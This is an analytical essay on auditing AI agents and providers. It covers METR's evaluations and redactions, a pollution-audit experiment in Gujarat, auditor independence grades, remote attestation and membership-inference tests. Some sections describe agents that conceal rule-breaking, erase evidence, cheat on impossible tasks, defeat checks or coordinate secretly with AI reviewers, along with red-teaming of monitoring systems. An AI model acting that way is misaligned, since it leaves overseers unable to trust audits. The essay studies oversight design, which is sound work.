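A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates transport accidents in the US, and suggested that legislation should require this if companies don't offer it. The criticism applies more to the investigation's scope than to the researchers' access. OpenAI gave them more data each time they returned, but more data on agents' reasoning would not have let them report on a question they had agreed not to examine.

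### Evaluators inside the company

METR has also examined companies' internal models in ordinary operation, without waiting for an incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies as a whole, on a cycle that doesn't depend on product releases. It drew on tests of models the companies had shared, information they supplied and public documents. The timing matters for confidential data because staff may use an unreleased model on real files months before any customer hears of it, and an assessment tied to a launch could miss that use.

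An evaluator working inside a company can also test a safeguard by trying to get past it. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees spent three weeks doing this with some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood employee. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. A log review could have shown that the monitors were on and raised alerts, but not how much they would miss.

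The auditor with the most extensive access so far produced a report that outsiders can hardly check. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This took about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic then removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

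METR had secured one protection against this. Under its risk assessment approach, published on 14 October 2026, it may disclose that a company has redacted something and whether its findings depend significantly on what is missing. The November report therefore includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's reading of the withheld evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

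A similar report on data handling might state that a provider's staff open customers' conversations only for permitted reasons, while withholding the access records that support this. The client would then have to trust the auditor instead of the provider. That is an improvement if the auditor saw the records and had no reason to favour the provider, but the client still couldn't repeat the check.

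Anthropic has since offered broader terms. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, six METR researchers have received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The November report doesn't come from this arrangement, because work on it began well before, according to a post on X by an Anthropic co-founder.

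Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of evaluator:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reviewer, such as the biosafety group SecureBio | Limited to a specific review | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Intermediate evaluator | More information | Without Anthropic's approval |
| Embedded evaluator, so far only METR | Close to that of an employee | Without Anthropic's approval, except for narrow categories of information |

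For an embedded evaluator, those categories include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are considerably more favourable than those of the November report, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors in the largest banks, although a bank doesn't choose its inspectors.

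This does not yet provide assurance about customers' data. The reports METR had listed by 5 November 2026 cover topics such as models' capabilities, misbehaving agents and automated research. None is an audit of whether a company handled customers' files as it had promised. An evaluator with employee-level access could presumably examine that if it were included in the evaluation's scope.

### Why companies limit access

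Companies most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible for a report on the pace of its research, but less persuasive for most questions about data handling, because a competitor would gain little from learning how many employees opened a client's files or when a server deleted them.

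Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate secrets, but note that other industries share theirs under contract with financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories. An AI company could show its most sensitive records to a few members of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. This would protect the company's secrets, but outside readers would still have to trust the auditor.

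Security concerns are harder to answer, because each auditor with access gives attackers another way in. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later somebody systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information either time, but an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies would be an attractive target. A company can reduce the risk by having auditors work on its machines, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR, but then the audited company controls the equipment.

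Companies also object to audits on the grounds of customers' privacy, which the audits are supposed to protect. To check whether the agent kept the law firm's folders confidential, an auditor may have to open some of them, and the clients never agreed to that. If she pastes their records into an outside AI model, she makes the same kind of disclosure she is investigating. When Hugging Face investigated its attack, it first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then switched to an openly available model on its own machines, and noted that this also kept the attacker data and the credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

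The auditor can do many checks without reading the records. She could write a search for the law firm to run on its own machines while she watches, and the firm could give her only counts and mismatches, such as the number of attachments in the gateway's log that have no matching approval. She would then open a document only where the records disagree. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Given METR's experience with its analysis agents, an auditor should use such summaries mainly to decide where to look, and insist on seeing the original for anything her verdict depends on.

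## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

METR investigated OpenAI at OpenAI's invitation and relied on the company for processing capacity. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR's researchers repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text they could process, which went from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million by their last visit. OpenAI agreed, but a company that disliked where an inquiry was heading could have responded slowly.

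Most auditors depend on the company they audit, because it chooses them and pays their fee. If one auditor reports too many problems, the company can hire another next year. It is usually hard to tell whether this affects the reports, since nobody knows what an auditor who didn't depend on the company would have written. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

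For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the Gujarat state pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. A team visits the plant in three different seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm.

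Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

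The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
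- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant passes and the reading doesn't attract attention.

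The following approximate figures, which cover all the pollutants, follow from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

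Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the most risk. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

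The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since every plant in the second group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets if nobody repeats the readings, and even with repeated readings, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business if plants can choose. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped.

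### What carries over to AI agents

A company that hires someone to audit its AI agent creates the same conflict of interest as a plant in Gujarat that hires its own auditor. The experiment also suggests that remedies may not be enough if they leave this arrangement in place. Gujarat already required auditors to be certified and rotated, and auditors could lose their licences, yet they were misreporting more than a quarter of their readings.

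The repeat checks are harder to copy when auditing AI agents. A second team can measure a chimney's gases again ten days later because they will be much the same, but an agent sends a particular email only once. A second auditor could check the mail gateway's log and would catch a first auditor who had ignored an unapproved email, but both would miss an email that was missing from the log.

A client could also test the auditor by secretly changing something at random and seeing whether the auditor reports it, as in a theoretical proposal by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite. For the law firm, someone outside the team that runs the agent could have it send ten harmless emails without approval during the year. An auditor who reports none of them either did not check properly or did not want to report what they found.

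Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, all measuring the same pollutants by standard methods. Anthropic has so far given employee-level access to one organisation, METR. A company would also have to open its systems to an auditor it didn't choose, and some candidates might not be competent to examine them.

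Finally, the plants had reason to fear an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of them. A client who receives a bad report about the law firm's agent can take her business elsewhere, which may worry a small firm but probably not a large AI provider. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. I expect the effect on what auditors report to carry over more readily than the effect on how companies behave.

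### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Software companies often reassure business customers by showing them a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, such as its restrictions on who can open customer data, against criteria published by the American Institute of CPAs. The examination always covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company also writes the description of the system that the accountants examine.

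A Type 1 report gives the accountants' opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The accountants usually test whether they worked by checking samples.

Suppose the law firm's controls require a person to approve every external email, and the accountants check 25 of the year's 5,000 emails. If one email went out without approval, the sample has a 0.5% chance of including it. If 50 did, the chance of including at least one is still only about 22%. A clean Type 2 report would therefore be some evidence that the firm usually obtains approval, but almost no evidence that it did so for a particular email on 6 March. If the firm's description left out the agent's mail account, the report would not cover the agent's emails.

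Customers also need to check whose controls a report covers. The law firm might share its model provider's SOC 2 report, which could describe well-protected servers, but the agent's email to a stranger would have gone through the law firm's own systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is further removed from individual events. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has this system and follows it, then typically issues a certificate for three years and returns every year for a smaller audit. The law firm could earn a certificate by properly assessing its agent's risks, assigning somebody to deal with incidents and learning from those that occur, and it could keep the certificate after the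 agent had emailed the wrong person.

For both SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, the company being examined picks and pays the examiner. The Gujarat results suggest asking what an examination cost. If the fee wouldn't cover the testing that the report describes, someone may have skipped the testing. The results don't show that SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates are false, since accounting firms have reputations to protect and can lose their licences or face lawsuits.

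### Licensing auditors

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes that governments set safety standards for companies that build AI models and license independent organisations to verify that the companies meet them. Companies that chose to take part would need a certificate from one of these organisations and would get some protection from liability in return.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl objects that such organisations would compete for customers on speed and cost. His main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and if one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank went to a competitor. The agencies also had government certification. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues supports part of this account.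 It compared ratings from an agency paid by debt issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found that they differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Scholl adds that punishment for bad audits can be light. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, had to pay just $745,000 in fines. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier's only serious penalty would be to refuse a certificate, which would mean losing the customer. An earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would at least have let private regulators impose smaller penalties.

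The audit firms in Gujarat were private businesses, and they became much more accurate once they no longer depended on the plants for work. He therefore goes too far in claiming that a market of auditors will always favour speed and cost over safety. Licensing could plausibly do some good if the licensing authority also assigned the auditors and checked a sample of their work. If it only keeps a list of approved firms, a developer can still look for the most lenient one.

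Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that contracts include standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. On payment, they say only that alternatives which make auditors less dependent on their clients should be explored urgently. They also recommend a nonprofit body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The United States has had such a body for the auditors of public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the American securities regulator argued for compulsory rotation of auditors when Congress was considering that act, and that Congress did not adopt the proposal.

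Existing rules on AI mostly let companies choose who assesses their systems. Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets suppliers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor approved by a member state, but the supplier can generally choose which one. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers can hire their own auditor as long as it has no disqualifying ties to them. The British government's risk toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, mentions testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be.

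### Grading three kinds of independence

An auditor appointed by a regulator might still use the same AI model as the agent, or rely on logs that the operator could have altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade three kinds of independence separately, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
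| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model version, instructions and tools | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Another vendor's model and tools, at most a shared cloud | The provider, but only before a witness receives the record |
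| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the attestation hardware |

The lowest of the three grades becomes the audit's overall grade. A regulator's appointee who runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events would score 3, 0 and 0, for an overall grade of 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved good report has to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor will sign a false report, a reviewer with the agent's blind spots will miss the same faults, and falsified evidence can mislead even an honest and competent auditor. If a company won't reveal which model it uses, the grade for technology can't exceed 1.

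To estimate how much each kind of independence contributes, they imagine an agent that compares a company's invoices with its orders. The probability that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent has missed is the product of two numbers, provided the evidence is good enough to reveal the fault at all:

P(found and reported) = P(reviewer catches it) × P(auditor reports it)

The first number depends on how much technology the reviewer shares with the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate it from the same common-cause shares they assumed in their comparison of reviewers, and it rises from 9.9% at grade 0 to 85.9% at grade 3. For the second number, which depends on who controls the auditor, they assume that an in-house team reports 60% of what it catches, an outside firm paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party reports everything. They then apply the formula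 to four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI reviewer.

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
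| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| In-house team, separate technology, attested logs | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's appointee, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If these numbers were right, a company would gain much less from hiring an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family than from giving its in-house team different technology and better records. The auditor appointed by the regulator does best on the first two faults but can't find the other two, because the operator could have altered the logs.

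However, nobody has measured these probabilities in real audits, and the assumed 90% reporting rate for outside firms looks optimistic compared with the results from Gujarat. For every 100 readings under the old system, the repeat checks found about 44 above the limit, while the auditors reported about 15, roughly a third as many. Under the new system, the repeat checks found about 38 and the auditors reported about 33. If the outside firm in the table had a reporting rate of one third, it would report about 3% of hidden instructions instead of 8.9%, and about a third of the rewritten logs instead of 90%. The comparison is rough, because some auditors in Gujarat probably never took the measurements and so had no results to conceal. It still suggests that Ghanem and Al-Bander may underestimate how much it matters who pays the auditor.

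The estimates also depend on other assumptions. The 5.9% for the in-house team ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% across the paper's plausible ranges for the two numbers behind it. The 51.6% falls to 30.6% without the assumption that separate technology nearly eliminates shared misses. The formula also leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves, so it probably underestimates teams that do more than pass on a second model's findings.

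### Is the lowest grade the right one?

Taking the lowest grade as the overall grade treats a 2 for control as equivalent to a 2 for technology, although each scale only ranks its own levels. Splitting one level of the control scale in two would change the overall grade of some audits, even though nothing about those audits had changed.

In the modelled results, the audit with the higher overall grade is not always the better one. An audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2 gets an overall 2 and has a 45.8% chance of reporting the fault it handles worst. The in-house team, with grades of 1, 3 and 3, gets an overall 1, but its chance of reporting the fault it handles worst is 51.6%. A buyer who accepted only audits with an overall grade of 2 or higher would reject the in-house team. The regulator's appointee in the table also gets an overall 1, but it has no chance of reporting the fault it handles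 worst.

Averaging the three grades would overstate an audit's strength more often than taking the minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared each overall score with the worst modelled result on a common scale, for all 64 combinations of grades. The average overstated an audit's strength in 92.2% of combinations, and the minimum in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% and predicted the worst result slightly better than the minimum did, but it understated the strength of more audits. They keep the minimum mainly because it identifies the weakest safeguard, and they require auditors to publish all three grades alongside it.

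That is sensible advice, and a client could probably ignore the overall grade. If the law firm shows her grades of 2, 0 and 2, she knows to ask why the auditor used the same model as the agent, and she should also ask who awarded the grades. The company whose fixed checks had cut some web pages short gave its own records a 2 for control, and Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that this is self-review. They also acknowledge that they may have an interest of their own, since anyone who proposes such a framework may benefit from a larger market for audits.

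### When more audits lead to better hiding

So far, the audited party has been a company or a plant, and the remedy has been to make its auditor more honest. But an honest auditor can still fail if an AI agent hides what it did. Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this case with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

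They start from a classic argument by Gary Becker. If a violation brings a gain g, and an audit with probability a leads to a penalty F, the violation doesn't pay when

a × F > g

The authorities can therefore inspect rarely as long as the penalty is large. This has limits with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, and an employee who faces absurd penalties will quit. An AI provider writes the agent's training objective, so it can in principle make the penalty as large as it likes.

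The argument changes when the agent can conceal a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent loses 100 points if it is exposed, but can erase all the evidence by giving up 5 points. One agent would gain 3 points from breaking a rule and another would gain 10.

| Share of tasks audited | Agent that would gain 3 | Agent that would gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Breaks the rule openly | Breaks the rule openly |
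| 20% | Obeys | Breaks the rule and erases the evidence |

At 2%, the expected penalty is 2 points, so neither agent gains by spending 5 on concealment. At 20%, the expected penalty is 20 points. The first agent would now lose points by breaking the rule, with or without concealment, so it obeys. The second still comes out 5 points ahead by breaking the rule and erasing the evidence. The auditor now finds no violations, although half of the agents are still breaking the rule. Even a penalty of a million points would not deter the second agent, because no audit would expose it.

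In Gans and Holden's more general model, stronger auditing also leads agents to better hide the violations it doesn't deter. A drop in detected violations could mean that agents are complying more or hiding violations better.

Rare audits can still deter every type of agent in the model if some evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which tasks the provider will audit. If concealment only halved the chance of exposure in the example, auditing 1% of tasks would be enough with a penalty of 10,000 points, because the second agent would face an expected loss of 50 points even after concealing the evidence. The repeat checks in Gujarat roughly met both conditions, because the colleges arrived unannounced and auditors could not change what came out of the chimney. The ordinary audit visits did not, because plants knew the dates and could switch on their filters for the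 day.

When an agent can erase all the evidence, the provider has to make violations less attractive or concealment more difficult. In the example, increasing the points lost through concealment from 5 to 12 would deter the second agent. Giving it 6 points for stopping and reporting that it can't complete the task by permitted means would also deter it. According to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, the paper examines an impossible task that earns credit only for completion. An agent that stops gets nothing, so if the worst penalty for cheating is also to get nothing, it has nothing to lose by cheating.

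Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the agents tried to defeat a check that was not in OpenAI's grader. Expecting an audit changed the agents' behaviour but did not make them stick to the permitted route.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often agents hide violations. A real agent may not weigh gains and penalties so neatly, and a huge deduction during training might have side effects, such as making the agent refuse harmless tasks. The two conditions are still useful for anyone planning an audit. The law firm could choose which emails to examine only after the agent has sent them, and take them from a gateway log that the agent can't edit.

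It would also need enough people to follow up what the checks find. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses a related model of regulators and firms to show that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. The problem is worst when people must review every flagged case and there are too few reviewers, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the number of violations the system detects. If the law firm's monitoring flags 200 emails a week and its one compliance officer can read 40, an agent's unapproved email has a good chance of going unread even if the system flags it.

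## Can a company show that it deleted data or never trained on it?

When the law firm's agent emails a client's summary, a mail gateway can record the delivery. Copying the same summary inside the provider's data centre may leave no record, and the original doesn't change. If the firm asks its provider to prove that it deleted the prompts from March, the provider could produce a signed deletion record for every prompt, but each record would show only that a program removed one copy. An engineer may have saved another copy while investigating a fault, and an old backup may contain a third. The deletion records would be the same whether or not other copies exist, so the claim is undecidable by Zhao's rule.

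If the provider stores prompts only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. The firm would still have to trust that nobody had copied the key or the unencrypted text.

Claims about training are even harder to prove. Training slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model, called parameters, for each batch of text. No parameter belongs to a particular document, so an auditor can't look up whether the finished model learned from a client's folder.

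For storage, at least, a provider can offer evidence in advance by showing that its servers run software that doesn't keep the data.

### Checking the code before sending the data

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that outsiders normally can't verify a provider's promise not to log prompts. A software update might add a line of logging, or part of the network might record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it. Remote attestation lets the user's device check which software a server is running before sending anything. This requires the server to have a processor with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrators can't read.

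Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in WhatsApp in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, an audit by the security company NCC Group. In simplified form, there are five steps:

1. When the protected software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. The hardware's maker has certified the key used for the signature.
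4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of published software.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the data so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

If the provider installs a version that saves prompts, the measurement changes and the device does not send data. The provider could add the new version to the published list, but researchers could then find the code that saves the prompts.

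Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers delete the data after returning the response. They encrypt their storage with keys that they never save and that change at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable after a restart. Staff can't log in remotely, and only types of log entry that Apple specified beforehand can leave the machine. Apple publishes cryptographic measurements of the server software in a tamper-evident log, and a device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear there.

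Apple promises to publish each version's software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update comes out. A phone might therefore send data to a version that outsiders can't inspect yet, although Apple couldn't later remove the entry unnoticed. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled programs, which are slow to analyse. Apple says in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* that it has released the source code of some important parts, including the software that checks attestations and the filter that decides which of a server's own log entries may leave it.

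With a system like this, the law firm would rely on a claim about one piece of software instead of a promise about every copy of a prompt. The firm would learn nothing from it about prompts that the provider's ordinary servers had already processed.

### Two audited counterparts

WhatsApp's system summarises unread messages on Meta's servers and is designed to prevent Meta from reading them. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days reviewing it and reported 21 problems. Meta had fixed 16 of them by the end of the review. The reviewers confirmed from the source code that the servers don't keep users' messages after processing. A second security company, Trail of Bits, spent 12 weeks on the system and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

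Google's counterpart is Private AI Compute, which NCC Group reviewed for 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that it differs from Apple's design in who checks the servers. The phone encrypts its request with a public key it already knows, and another Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts the request only after Google's central control system has checked the server's attestation, so the user relies on Google to verify its own servers. At the time of the audit, Google published hashes of its software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

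Anderson and colleagues concluded that this design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still decide to expose user data to outsiders. The law firm's own mail gateway had the same weakness from a client's point of view.

Both companies chose and paid their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The findings about WhatsApp were still unflattering enough to suggest the auditors looked hard. Google's audit excluded the phone apps and the platform the protected servers run on, and for some components the public got only a summary of a private report.

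### What a valid attestation leaves open

A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a settings file that the servers loaded after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used that file to run extra code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. The hardware-signed report also contained nothing specific to the current connection, so someone who had broken into one server once could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate Meta's system.

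Meta corrected both flaws before launch. Of the 28 problems, it fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. Users could not have found such flaws themselves, because their phones would have shown a successful check throughout. The audits describe the system as it was in 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code was still changing during their review, and Meta's technical description of the system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), reached a third version in October 2026.

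Attestations from smaller services may cover less. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* examined one attested AI service and found that the attestation couldn't show whether somebody had added a key giving full remote access to the protected area. The hardware also didn't measure the software that ran the model. Bednar still considered the attestation substantially better evidence than an ordinary promise.

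It is harder to avoid trusting the hardware's maker. A chip needs access to the data it processes, so its designers could always build in a way to extract that data, as Anderson and colleagues point out. In theory, a server could compute on data that stays encrypted. Such methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation. Google designs the chips that run its models, and Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that Apple effectively owns the keys behind its attestations.

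In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, on hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so one dishonest vendor could not fake it alone. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

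Physical access is another weakness. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that academic researchers with access to a server's memory connections extracted secret attestation keys and could fake a successful attestation. AMD and Intel responded that their protections were never meant to cover physical attacks. This matters for an audit because the company making the claim usually owns the servers or rents them from a partner.

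Finally, attestation doesn't cover what an agent sends elsewhere. In Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green imagines an agent that plans a dinner for six people. On a protected server, it reads the user's messages, which reveal that one guest has an allergy and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it might pass thirty facts about the guests to an ordinary search service. The search company would then have those facts, even though the protected server worked as promised. A reader replied that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet, and that outside actions might go through apps on the phone. If so, the example would not apply to Apple's product, but it would still apply to any agent that can search the web or send email.

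Otsuka and colleagues make the same distinction for credentials that identify a running program. These credentials prove that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but they don't guarantee what it will do next. In the law firm's case, attestation of the model could show that the provider kept no copy of the client's folder, even if the agent had emailed the folder to the wrong person.

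### Testing whether a model learned from a document

Attestation of the servers that answer requests doesn't show what a company used for training, so researchers have tried to find out from the finished model. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the text it learns from. A membership inference test checks whether the model gives a document a higher probability than it would have if the document hadn't been in its training data.

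It is hard to estimate how predictable the document would have been if the model had not trained on it. Any model trained on contracts can predict a standard confidentiality clause. The strongest tests involve training many comparison models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. A law firm could not do this for a large commercial model, and many providers don't reveal the probabilities that even the simpler tests need.

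Suppose the firm tests 1,000 documents, and the provider trained on 20 of them. The test flags 20% of the documents the provider trained on and 5% of the rest.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used for training | 20 | 4 |
| Not used | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 53 |

Only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. The firm couldn't rely on the total number of flags either, because an innocent provider would get about 50.

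The invented test is about as good as the best results for large models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings they did barely better than guessing, partly because these models see most documents only about once, among an enormous amount of other text. Some earlier tests seemed to work because the documents known to be in the training data were older than the others, so the tests were partly detecting dates. The law firm would make the same mistake if it compared its old files with letters written after the model's release.

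Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger method, which uses comparison models, on language models of up to a billion parameters. They could distinguish training documents from others better than chance, but in realistic settings the AUROC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a test with an AUROC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 5% of other documents identifies about 18% of the training documents. Tests work better when a company has trained a model repeatedly on a small collection, as it might to adapt the model to legal work.

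### Planting a record in advance

I made up the false positive rate in the example. For a real model, Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can estimate the rate soundly, because that would require a version of the same model trained without the document. They recommend randomising before training starts.

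The law firm could write 1,000 similar sentences about an invented client, each with a different random reference number. It would include one of them, chosen at random, in the material it sends to the provider and keep the other 999 secret. When the provider releases a new model, the firm would check which of the 1,000 sentences the model predicts best. If the model never saw the planted sentence, the probability that it ranks first is 1 in 1,000, which the firm can calculate without a comparison model.

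The calculation applies to a single test. If the firm checked 50 models that had never seen the sentence, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The firm should use a different sentence for each recipient, because otherwise a positive result would show that the text reached a training set, but not who passed it on.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length sentences went undetected even when they appeared 100 times. Longer sentences repeated far more often were detectable, with an AUROC of 0.75. A client's folder would rarely contain the same sentence hundreds of times, and providers often remove repeated text before training.

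If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is stronger evidence that it was trained on the client's copy, although the text may have come from somewhere else. For example, a witness statement in the client's folder might also be on a public court website. Few documents will produce such evidence, because models can't recite most of their training data.

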